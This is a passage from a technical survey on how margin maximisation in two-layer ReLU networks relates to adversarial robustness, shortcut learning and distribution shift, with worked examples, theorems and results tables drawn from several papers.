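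In a two-layer ReLU network, every training point is at least twice the normalised margin away from the boundary. The normalised margin here is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖², where θ is the vector of all the weights. A hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v changes the score by at most |v|‖w‖ per unit of distance. Since 2|v|‖w‖ ≤ v² + ‖w‖², these products sum to at most ‖θ‖²/2 over all units. The distance to the boundary is therefore at least the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖²/2, which is twice the normalised margin.

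A large normalised margin therefore guarantees some robustness, but the guarantee can be very loose. The sum assumes all units are active and push the score in the same direction. Even an exact Lipschitz constant describes the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, whereas an attacker starting from a training point is limited by the slope near that point.

### A hundred orthogonal inputs

An example adapted from Vardi and colleagues shows how much the two margins can differ. It has m = 100 training inputs in d = 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to each other, with half labelled +1 and half −1. Each input has length √d = 100, which for typical data means coordinates of about 1 in size.

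Three networks give every example a margin of exactly 1. The first has two units. One has a weight vector equal to the sum of the positive inputs divided by d, and the other has the same for the negative inputs. The second network has a separate unit for each example, with weight vector xᵢ/d. The third also has a unit for each example, but with weight vector 2xᵢ/d and a bias of −1. The outgoing weights are +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones.

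The table gives normalised margins with the two layers rescaled to make ‖θ‖ as small as possible without changing the network's output.

| Network | Normalised margin | Distance guaranteed by the normalised margin | Distance guaranteed by the exact Lipschitz constant | Input-space margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared units | 3.54 | 7.1 | 10 | 10 |
| One unit per example, no bias | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
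| One unit per example, bias −1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 | at least 50 |

Among these networks, robustness falls as the normalised margin rises. The network with the smallest normalised margin tolerates perturbations at least five times as large as the network with the largest margin does.

The shared network is fragile because its two units between them respond to all 100 training inputs. A positive training input activates the positive unit and gives the negative unit an input of zero. An attacker can lower its score by subtracting a small multiple of every positive training input and adding a small multiple of every negative one. Each of these 100 changes lowers the score. Together they reduce it by √(m/d) = 0.1 per unit of distance, and it reaches zero after √(d/m) = 10 units.

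In the network with biases, a training input activates only its own unit, and every other unit receives −1. The input must move a distance of at least √d/2 = 50 to activate another unit. Until then, the score changes by at most 0.02 times the distance moved, so reducing it from 1 to zero also takes a move of 50.

Giving each example its own unit is not enough for robustness, as the network with separate units and no biases shows. On a training input, the other units receive exactly zero, so a tiny perturbation can activate all 50 units of the opposite class. In Vardi and colleagues' version of this example, there are as many inputs as dimensions, and a perturbation of length 2√2 changes a score from 1 to −1 however large the dimension d is.

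Maximising the normalised margin favours the shared units because sharing needs smaller weights. A single unit that outputs 1 on all 50 positive examples needs a weight vector of length 0.07, while fifty separate units need vectors of length 0.01 each, or 0.5 in total. No bias-free network of any width can do better than sharing. Because the inputs are orthogonal, a unit's outputs on the 50 positive examples add up to at most √50 × 100 × ‖w‖, and the network's outputs on those examples must total at least 50. The products v‖w‖ for the positive units must therefore add up to at least 0.07, and the same holds for the negative units.

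The shared network becomes less robust as the number of examples, m, grows. Two inputs with opposite labels are √(2d) apart, so no classifier can keep both more than √(d/2), or 71 here, from its boundary. The shared network achieves a fraction √(2/m) of that distance, which is 14 per cent with 100 examples and all of it with two. The two-example result agrees with Smorodinsky and colleagues' analysis of a two-neuron network, in which the maximum-margin limit is as robust as possible, although gradient descent approaches it slowly.

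### The theorem for nearly orthogonal inputs

Vardi and colleagues proved the same for inputs that are only roughly orthogonal and for every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, so the result covers every network that gradient flow can approach once the training loss is small enough. Their networks have bias terms and can have any number of units.

They first show that a robust network exists. Suppose all m inputs have length √d and the inner product of any two is at most cd in size, for some constant c below 1. Give each example its own unit with

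wᵢ = 2xᵢ/(d(1 − c)), bᵢ = −(1 + c)/(1 − c), vᵢ = yᵢ.

On a training input, the matching unit receives 1 and every other unit receives −1 or less. A perturbation of length (1 − c)√d/4 changes each of these values by at most 1/2, so the matching unit stays active, the others stay inactive, and the prediction cannot change.

The result about KKT points needs a stricter condition. If p is the largest size of an inner product between two different training inputs, then

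m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

If each class also contains at least a fixed share of the examples, there is a single vector z, a positive multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, with length of order √(d/m), such that subtracting z from any positive training input gives a score of −1 or below, and adding z to any negative input gives a score of 1 or above.

The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which force every unit's weights to be a combination of training inputs:

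wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ.

Here λᵢ ≥ 0 is the coefficient of example i, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is active on example i, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 if its input is zero. In a unit with a positive outgoing weight, positive examples therefore appear with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign, and these signs are reversed if the outgoing weight is negative.

Subtracting a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ from a positive training input changes the input to each unit. If the training inputs are exactly orthogonal, all the examples in a unit's weights contribute to this change with the same sign. If they are nearly orthogonal, the other examples can cancel at most a fraction mp/d of each contribution, and the condition on m keeps this fraction below about a third. The subtraction therefore lowers the input to every positive unit, or leaves it unchanged, and raises the input to the negative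 units.

Raising a negative unit's input has no effect while the unit is inactive, so the proof splits the move into two parts. Vardi and colleagues show that no negative unit starts far below its threshold. A short first part therefore brings them all to threshold or above, and any further increase lowers the score. The negative units must also have substantial total weight, because they have to give the negative examples a margin of 1. This means a short second part is enough to lower the score by 2. Since every training example has a margin of exactly 1 under these conditions, the score ends at −1 or below.

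The required multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ is of order 1/m, and the sum has length about √(md), so the perturbation has length of order √(d/m). For the 100 orthogonal inputs, the constants in the proof give a perturbation of about 40. That is twice the size needed to bring the shared network's score to −1, and not much less than the 50 that the robust network tolerates. The gap is clearer with more examples. At the theorem's limit of 3,333 orthogonal inputs, the proof gives a perturbation of about 9, while the shared network's boundary is only 1.7 away.

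### Beyond the theorem's sample limit

The limit on m is severe for inputs with random directions. Two random vectors of length √d have an inner product of magnitude about √d, so in 10,000 dimensions the condition holds for only about a dozen examples. Vardi and colleagues extended the theorem to larger training sets in which only the examples with the smallest margin need to satisfy the condition, but identifying those examples requires training the network.

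They also tested whether the effect persists in larger samples. They drew inputs uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000, gave them random labels and trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units. To get close to a KKT point, they raised the learning rate by 10 per cent every 100 steps until the loss fell below 10^(−30). Training sets ranged from √d to d^1.5 examples, and the upper limit is about 32,000 when d = 1,000.

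They then moved the examples along the direction from the theorem, which they computed from the examples whose margins were within 10 per cent of the smallest. At every sample size, a perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predictions on all of these examples, which made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. In a separate experiment with m = d, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units barely changed the size of the perturbation.

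These results suggest that the limit on m comes from the proof method, as Vardi and colleagues conjecture. But the results do not show what happens on data with real structure, because the labels were random and the networks could only memorise the training set.

### Good test accuracy and poor robustness

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that even networks that generalise well can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They assume that the inputs come from k clusters, where k is not too large relative to d and the cluster centres are nearly orthogonal. Each cluster has a centre of length √d, a single label, and Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, where σ is at most 1.

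With at least k(ln d)² training examples and large enough d, every KKT point has test error close to zero, whatever the width of the network. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the smallest possible sample, because an algorithm cannot learn the label of a cluster that is missing from its training data. The theorem also sets an upper limit on the sample size, but that limit grows faster than any power of d.

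If both labels have a fixed share of the clusters, networks at the same KKT points change their predictions on nearly every test input under a perturbation of order √(d/k) along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. A robust network again exists, with one unit per cluster, whose weights are 4/d times the cluster's centre and whose bias is −2. Changing this network's prediction on a typical test input takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

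When σ tends to zero, the training set becomes repeated copies of k points, and the result reduces to the theorem of Vardi and colleagues with m = k. The worked example then also explains why the network is both accurate and fragile. A clean input has a large component along one cluster centre and almost none along the others, so a network that adds up all the directions in a class still classifies it correctly, but an attacker can perturb the input along all k directions at once.

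Frei and colleagues show that a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the labelled centres classifies nearly every input correctly. With the weights scaled by 1/d, its score is typically about 1 in size and its slope is of order √(k/d), so it is also vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. The KKT conditions make the ReLU network similarly sensitive to all k directions, although its nonlinear units could have responded to one cluster at a time.

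A nearest-neighbour classifier is more robust in this setting. If σ = 1/√d, inputs from the same cluster are within a distance of order 1 of each other, while different clusters are of order √d apart. Copying the label of the nearest training example is therefore accurate and tolerates perturbations of order √d. A wide network trained on the same data is about as accurate but much less robust, so it behaves differently from a nearest-neighbour lookup.

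The theorem needs far more dimensions when the noise is larger. With exactly orthogonal cluster centres and σ = 1/√d, its condition on the clusters allows 26 in 10,000 dimensions. With σ = 1, the noise in an input is about as long as the cluster centre, and even ten clusters need about 50 million dimensions. Frei and colleagues deliberately chose well-separated clusters. If inputs with different labels were close together, no classifier could be robust, and fragility would not be evidence about the training algorithm.

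### One perturbation for many inputs and networks

The perturbation in both theorems is universal, meaning that the same vector works for every input, up to sign, and transferable, meaning that it works for different trained networks. Both properties follow from its formula, which uses the training examples or the cluster centres and their labels, but not the network's weights. Every KKT point is vulnerable to it, so changing the width or the random starting weights does not help. An attacker who knew the data could construct the perturbation without access to the network.

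Experimenters had already found universal and transferable perturbations in deep networks. The theorems offer a possible explanation, which is that networks trained on the same data learn similar sums of features and so are vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction. This is an advantage over explanations that treat adversarial perturbations as accidents of a particular network's weights. But the experimental findings are only indirect evidence that the explanation applies to deep networks, since other mechanisms could also make separately trained networks share a weakness.

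### A different activation function

Changing the hidden units can remove the conflict between margin and robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, use a polynomial ReLU unit, whose output is

([w·x]₊)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

where [a]₊ = max(a, 0) as before. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For inputs of length 1, it multiplies the ReLU output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. A larger p therefore penalises units that point away from the input.

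Suppose there are 100 orthogonal cluster centres of length 1, half of them in the negative class, and each has its own unit. An attacker spreads a perturbation of length r evenly over the 50 negative centres, so each negative unit receives r/√50. With ordinary ReLU units, their outputs add up to 7.1r, so a small r is enough to overturn a score of 1. If the ReLU outputs are cubed (p = 3), they add up to only 0.14r³, and spreading the perturbation has almost no effect.

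Min and Vidal compare two explicit classifiers for k clusters of this kind, with a small amount of noise. The first uses ordinary ReLU units pointing along the average of each class, and perturbations slightly longer than 1/√k (0.32 when k = 10) defeat it. The second has one polynomial unit per cluster, with p of at least 2, and withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. Both classifiers are accurate on clean data, so one could not tell from test accuracy which of them a network had learned.

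The polynomial network is also homogeneous in its weights, so normalised margins can be compared again. A unit shared by 50 positive centres has a cosine of 1/√50 with each. To output 1 on all of them, it needs a product |v|‖w‖ of 7.1 when p = 1, but 354 when p = 3. Fifty separate units need a total of 50 for either p. Sharing therefore gives the larger normalised margin for ordinary ReLU units (p = 1), and separate units do for p = 3. The two are equal at p = 2.

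For any p above 2, each unit in the maximum-margin solution to this idealised problem points along a single centre. This is because the squared cosines between a unit and the orthogonal centres sum to at most 1, and raising the cosines to a higher power reduces the sum unless the unit is aligned with one centre. Maximising the normalised margin then leads to the robust classifier. The fragility in the earlier theorems therefore depends on how the architecture turns weights into scores, and is not a general consequence of maximising a margin.

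Training may not find this solution, since a KKT point may not be the optimum. In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal proved that the two explicit classifiers are robust and conjectured that gradient flow from very small starting weights would learn them, for p = 1 and for a range of p starting at 3.

They supported the conjecture by analysing the early phase of training, when the weights turn but hardly grow. A unit with a positive outgoing weight turns towards a sum of the labelled examples that activate it, each weighted in proportion to the (p − 1)th power of its cosine with the unit's weight vector. With p = 1, all active examples count equally, so the unit turns towards the class average. With p = 3, an example with cosine 0.6 counts four times as much as one with cosine 0.3, which favours alignment with a single cluster. The analysis used the exact cluster centres as training data.

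In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks were close to the predicted classifiers, and the network with p = 3 was much more robust. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal later proved that gradient flow leads shallow polynomial ReLU networks to robust solutions on clustered data. That guarantee applies to continuous-time training and does not bound the number of steps gradient descent needs.

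The method also helped on real images. Min and Vidal trained networks with one hidden layer to tell odd from even MNIST digits. A larger p made the networks more robust to attacks that can change every pixel by a limited amount, and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest that greater variety in the hidden units' outputs may be the cause. They found a similar improvement on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, using features from a deep network trained on other images.

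### Feature averaging during training

The theorems about KKT points describe the limit of training, which networks may approach very slowly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, showed that the fragility can appear much earlier. They trained only the first layer of a two-layer network, using gradient descent on the logistic loss for a finite number of steps. The data formed clusters with orthogonal centres of length √d and noise of variance 1 in every direction.

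After on the order of 1/η training steps, where η is the learning rate, each unit's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of its own class's cluster centres. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging, where each centre is a feature. The network classifies almost all clean test inputs correctly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) make it misclassify almost all of them. The theorem holds for up to roughly e^√k steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

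The proof tracks the coefficient of each cluster centre in each unit's weights. Examples from different clusters keep nearly equal losses throughout training, so they contribute nearly equally to the updates. The coefficients of all the centres in a unit's own class therefore grow together, roughly like log(ηt) after t steps, and no unit specialises in a single cluster. The coefficients of the other class's centres stay close to zero.

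This confirms the conjecture of Min and Vidal for ordinary ReLU units, in a slightly different setting. It also means that stopping gradient descent before it gets close to a KKT point does not avoid the problem. But the result assumes that the dimension is at least of order k^10 and the number of examples at least of order k^7. For ten clusters, ignoring constants, that is 10 billion dimensions and 10 million examples. Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, so the true requirements are probably much weaker.

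### Finer labels

Feature averaging happens when the labels don't distinguish between clusters of the same class. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from. To recover a binary classifier, they summed the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative clusters.

Under similar assumptions, they proved that gradient descent then aligns each unit with one cluster centre. The resulting binary classifier is accurate on clean inputs and withstands perturbations of up to √d/10, which is optimal up to a constant factor. It needs no biases to suppress the other clusters because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives almost all the probability to the cluster with the highest score.

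The finer labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues constructed another network that identifies every cluster correctly but mixes the features of each class. In this network, each cluster's unit points along its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. The training loss is almost zero, yet perturbations of order √(d/k) make the binary classifier misclassify inputs. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so its implicit bias helps robustness here.

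Li and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They trained one version on two labels, each covering five of the original ten classes. They trained the other on all ten classes and then converted its output to the same two labels. They attacked both with projected gradient descent, which searches for a harmful perturbation within a fixed distance of the input. On both data sets, the version trained on ten labels kept higher accuracy as the permitted distance grew. The same was true when they limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

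This is encouraging evidence for finer labels, but weaker evidence that feature averaging makes deep networks fragile, because ten labels give a network more information about every image, which could improve robustness in other ways. The most direct evidence comes from two-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained on image features from CLIP, a large model already trained to match images with text. The units mixed the features of several CIFAR-10 classes when trained with two labels, but mostly separated those features when trained with ten.

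### How much this explains in large networks

Vardi and colleagues believe that adversarial examples are a consequence of implicit bias. Their theorem and later ones prove this for two-layer networks on particular data, but leave deeper networks as an open problem. Bias towards a large normalised margin can stop a network from becoming robust even when it has enough units and the data allow it. Earlier work had suggested that robustness might require more parameters, and Frei and colleagues show that having more parameters is not sufficient.

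The size of the perturbations is harder to reconcile with real adversarial examples, which can be too small for people to notice. In the cluster model with k clusters, the harmful perturbation is about 1/√k times the length of the input, or 32 per cent for ten clusters. A 1 per cent perturbation would require about 10,000 clusters, ignoring constants, and Frei and colleagues' theorem would then require more than six million input dimensions, even with very little noise. A deep network might build many such features internally, but the theorems do not cover that case.

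Near-orthogonality is also a strong assumption for raw images, which often share brightness and background. Min and Vidal subtracted the average image from MNIST before training, and images of different digits had small or negative correlations only after this step. Li and colleagues found that CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images roughly fit the cluster model. The theory may therefore describe the last layers of a deep network better than its response to pixels. But an attacker changes the pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far a small pixel change moves the features.

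Margin maximisation cannot be the only cause of fragility. Vardi and colleagues cite proofs that some ReLU networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations before any training. Min and Vidal cite proofs that no robust classifier exists for some data distributions. A different implicit bias would not be enough to explain or remove the weakness in either case. The optimiser may also matter, since Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that guarantees for gradient flow may not apply to adaptive methods such as Adam.

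## Does a large margin protect against shortcuts and distribution shift?

A large margin does not, in general, protect against shortcuts or distribution shift. A maximum-margin classifier may rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts every label correctly, because the shortcut lets it reach the same margins with smaller weights. On other data, networks that rely on a shortcut reach smaller margins than they could have.

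### A guarantee for one distribution

The margin bounds limit the error only on new examples from the same distribution as the training set.

A classifier with an error rate of 10 per cent could be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 10 per cent of the data and right on everything else. If that group grows to 90 per cent of the data, the error rate rises to 90 per cent, even though the weights and the training margins have not changed.

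A bound on the error carries over to a new distribution only with an assumption about the shift. If no example is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the error can grow by at most a factor of c. Here c is 9. If the new data include inputs that could not occur before, no value of c is large enough.

Low error on the training distribution does not rule out a shortcut either. For high-dimensional regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the shortcut, so using the shortcut can improve predictions as long as the distribution stays the same.

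### A faint sign and a bright scanner

In the earlier example, a hospital scanned most of its sick patients on a brighter machine. Each scan has a faint sign of disease, with value y, which always matches the label. It also has a brightness of 10 or −10, which agrees with the label on 90 of the 100 training scans. The other ten, where it disagrees, are the exceptions. The remaining coordinates are noise. As in earlier examples, the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, and each has length 20.

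A classifier that uses only the faint sign needs a weight of 1 to give every scan a margin of 1. One that uses brightness needs a weight of only 0.1 to do the same for the 90 typical scans. That weight gives the 10 exceptions a margin of −1, so the classifier must raise each of their margins by 2 by memorising the scan's noise, which takes a weight component of length 2/20 = 0.1 per exception. The squared length of all its weights is then 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11, compared with 1 for the faint-sign classifier, so its normalised margin is 3.0 instead of 1.

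The maximum-margin classifier uses a mixture and reaches 3.4. Its margins come from these sources:

| Scan | Faint sign | Brightness | Memorised noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, typical | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Training, exception | 0.09 | −0.70 | 1.61 | 1 |
| Fresh, typical | 0.09 | 0.70 | about 0 | 0.79 |
| Fresh, exception | 0.09 | −0.70 | about 0 | −0.61 |

It labels every training scan correctly and gets fresh exceptions wrong.

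This requires three conditions. First, the classifier must be able to memorise. Without the noise coordinates, the margins of a typical scan and an exception average to the faint sign's contribution. That contribution must therefore be at least 1, and the shortest solution gives brightness no weight, however strong it is. Second, the faint sign, which is the reliable feature, must be weak. If it were as strong as brightness, it would supply 0.91 of the margin and brightness only 0.07. Third, exceptions must be rare. With 50 scans of each kind, the maximum-margin classifier gives brightness no weight and classifies fresh exceptions correctly. Its normalised margin is only 2.2, so the data set with the smaller margin produces the better classifier.

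### Why more data can favour the shortcut

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* why classifiers use shortcuts in tasks that look easy. In their tasks, the reliable features determine the label. The shortcut takes two values and, given the label, is independent of the reliable features. With one reliable coordinate and one shortcut coordinate, the data consist of four points, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut.

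With real images, by contrast, fitting more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues turned MNIST images into 50,000 random features and computed the maximum-margin linear classifier for growing training sets. Each new example adds a constraint, so the required weight norm cannot fall, and it kept rising. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare, difficult images, but did not prove this.

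Fitting only the exceptions with the reliable features is therefore much cheaper than fitting the whole training set. A classifier can use the shortcut for the typical examples and spend a small additional norm on the exceptions. Let κ be the norm needed to fit the exceptions divided by the norm needed to fit everything, both without the shortcut. If the shortcut takes the values ±1, its weight w in the maximum-margin solution satisfies, apart from small correction terms,

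1 − 2√κ ≤ w ≤ 1/κ − 1.

With κ = 1/16, w is at least 0.5. Reversing the shortcut lowers a typical example's margin by 2w, which is enough to reduce a margin of 1 to zero. With κ = 0.9, w is at most 0.11, so the same reversal does little harm.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in residual networks. In one test, they added a line to CIFAR-10 images whose colour matched the class in half of the training images. Accuracy fell by at least about 10 per cent when the link between colour and class changed.

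Another test used photographs of cats and dogs in which colour was unrelated to the label. Almost all of the 18,000 training images were bluish, and about 20 were greenish. Accuracy fell by about 20 per cent or more on greenish test images. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the network used the difference between the blue and green channels. This difference shows the animal in bluish images and its photographic negative in greenish ones, so it acts as a shortcut that comparing colours with labels would not reveal.

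### Shortcuts that gradient descent is slow to forget

A shortcut can influence a classifier even when the maximum-margin solution ignores it. Suppose the shortcut in the four-point problem takes the values ±1 and agrees with the label on 90 per cent of examples. Under gradient flow from zero on the average exponential loss, the weights behave as in the earlier two-point run. The shortcut's weight levels off at (1/2) ln 9 ≈ 1.10, while the reliable weight keeps growing, to 6.4 after 1,000 units of time and 13.3 after a million.

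The classifier labels all four points correctly throughout. But after 1,000 units of training time, reversing the shortcut and making it six times as strong as in training would flip the prediction. Even after a million units, a reversed shortcut a little over twelve times as strong would be enough. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in tasks of this kind the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks like 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that grows with the strength of the correlation.

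They isolated this effect in neural networks by copying training examples. They started with a balanced data set in which every image appeared once with each version of the shortcut, then duplicated the typical examples until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than those trained on the balanced one. The maximum-margin solution cannot account for this difference, because duplicating examples leaves that solution unchanged.

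### Larger models and rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, showed that making a model larger can improve its average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on rare groups. They used two image data sets. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, it predicts whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, which is correlated with the background. They divided each data set into four groups by label and shortcut (gender or background) and measured the error in the worst group.

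The training loss gave rare groups more weight, so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60 per cent, with the highest error on blond men. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6 per cent for a small model and 42.4 per cent for the best model that fitted the training set. Without the extra weight, the worst-group error was high at every model size.

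The weighting stops working because, if a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the weighted logistic loss approaches the same maximum-margin solution as on the ordinary loss. Weighting the ten exceptional scans nine times as heavily would therefore change the early training steps but not the solution that training approaches.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that this limit can perform very badly on some groups. In their model the reliable feature is noisy, so a classifier that uses it must memorise a fixed share of all n training examples, and its squared norm grows with n. The shortcut has almost no noise, so a classifier that uses it memorises only the exceptions, and its squared norm grows with the number of exceptions. If typical examples outnumber exceptions by at least 2,000 to one, the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of some group wrong. Without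 the noise features, a weighted classifier can keep every group's error below a quarter.

Discarding data works better than weighting it, because it changes the constraints that the maximum-margin classifier must satisfy. With ten typical scans and ten exceptions, the maximum-margin classifier in the scanner example gives brightness no weight. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4 per cent of the training images, with equal numbers in each group. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. The small network trained on all the images had errors of 25.6 and 11.3 per cent, respectively. Discarding data in this way requires group labels for the training data, and the smaller sample may increase error on harder tasks.

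### Equal margins instead of large ones

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that shortcut learning requires neither a noisy reliable feature nor an overparameterised model. They point out that in the model of Sagawa and colleagues, even the best possible classifier for the training distribution would use the shortcut. They also object that Nagarajan and colleagues show when the shortcut gets some weight, but not when that weight makes accuracy on the exceptions worse than chance.

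Their own example has 1,000 training inputs in 300 dimensions. One coordinate equals the label, a second is a shortcut ten times as large that agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss for 50,000 epochs and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. Training accuracy was 100 per cent and test accuracy was below 40 per cent. Early in training, the classifier was right on about 90 per cent of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and 30 per cent of those where it disagreed.

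The classifier has fewer weights than there are examples, so it cannot memorise every example, but it only has to memorise about 100 exceptions. Adding the sum of their noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, to the weights raises each exception's margin in proportion to the dimension d. The effect on other examples is random and grows only as √d. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature if exceptions are rare enough and the shortcut and the dimension are large enough.

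They propose making the margins equal instead of making the smallest one large. In their example, giving every data point the margin b means solving 1,000 equations in 300 unknowns. Placing a weight of b on the reliable feature solves them all, and with probability 1 this is the only solution.

They encourage equal margins with losses that fall as the margin m grows to a threshold and rise beyond it. One is the logistic loss evaluated at m(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of m, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and T is a constant. This loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. Another, spectral decoupling, from earlier work by Pezeshki and colleagues, adds a multiple of the squared score to the logistic loss.

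Puli and colleagues tested four such losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity. They compared the losses with ordinary training and with two methods that train an ordinary model to guess which examples are exceptions, then train a second model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

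| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice (two stages) | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| Correct-n-Contrast (two stages) | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| Four equal-margin losses, range | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 |

These runs used group labels in the validation set to choose settings and stopping times. Without those labels, ordinary training fell to 57.5 per cent on CelebA, while the equal-margin losses reached 70.3 to 76.7 per cent. The equal-margin losses also beat all three alternatives on the other two data sets. Each figure averages only two runs, and the two runs of ordinary training on CelebA differed widely.

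The theorem about equal margins does not explain these encouraging gains. The networks had more weights than training examples, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that many equal-margin solutions exist in that case. In the scanner example, the maximum-margin classifier already gives every training scan a margin of exactly 1 and still relies on brightness, so equalising the margins would change nothing.

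Another possible explanation is that these losses keep a network from fitting the exceptions too closely. Puli and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best model came from epoch 13, when the loss was about 0.4 in both the typical and exceptional groups. A logistic loss of 0.4 corresponds to a margin of only 0.7, so this model was far from the maximum-margin limit.

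### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In the scanner example, using the shortcut increases the margin. By contrast, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found networks that ignored useful features and had small input-space margins as a result. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions, which many researchers had given as a reason why networks generalise well.

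Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. A linear feature needs one threshold, while a "slab" feature with five slabs needs four because the two classes alternate along the line. They built data sets with one linear coordinate and 49 slab coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly.

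Trained networks used only the linear coordinate. Shuffling its values between examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab coordinates had no effect. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100 per cent accuracy. The pattern held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for SGD, Adam and RMSProp.

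They found the same with images that had an MNIST digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 vehicle in the other. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four large convolutional networks classified the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the vehicles alone. These networks would fail on new data if the digit were a shortcut that no longer worked there.

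Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy on the training distribution. In another experiment, the linear coordinate could predict only 95 per cent of labels, while each slab coordinate could predict all of them. Networks again relied on the linear coordinate and reached 94 to 95 per cent test accuracy, although 100 per cent was possible.

The effect on robustness is larger. A classifier that averages the evidence from all d coordinates has an input-space margin of order √d, because an attacker must change many coordinates at once. The trained networks used only one coordinate, so an attacker could concentrate on it, and their margins did not grow with d. On the combined images, more than 99 per cent of a successful perturbation was in the digit. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs, increased the margin somewhat, but the networks still did not use the complex features.

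These results are consistent with the theorems about gradient descent. Shah and colleagues' theorem covers a two-layer network after a bounded number of steps on the hinge loss, and they stopped their experiments when the training loss fell below 0.01. The normalised margin may still have been far from its limit. Even in the limit, a network may reach a KKT point that is not optimal, or have a large normalised margin but a small input-space margin. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity bias describes early training and cannot explain why a classifier prefers one linear feature to another.

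It is less clear how often natural data produce such an extreme preference. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because a feature had no general definition. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### Margin measures on altered images

Many shifts, such as blur or noise from a poor camera, involve no shortcut. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether measures taken on the original data can rank networks by how well they perform on altered images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings, then tested the networks on clean images, corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) and sequences of slightly perturbed images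 (CIFAR-10-P).

For each measure, they compared networks that differed in one setting and computed the measure's rank correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy. A score of 1 means the measure always ranks the gaps correctly, and 0 means no relationship. The margin in the table is the tenth percentile of the margins across examples, and sharpness is the rise in loss after a small change to the weights.

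| Measure | Clean images | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse margin | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Length of the weights over margin | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
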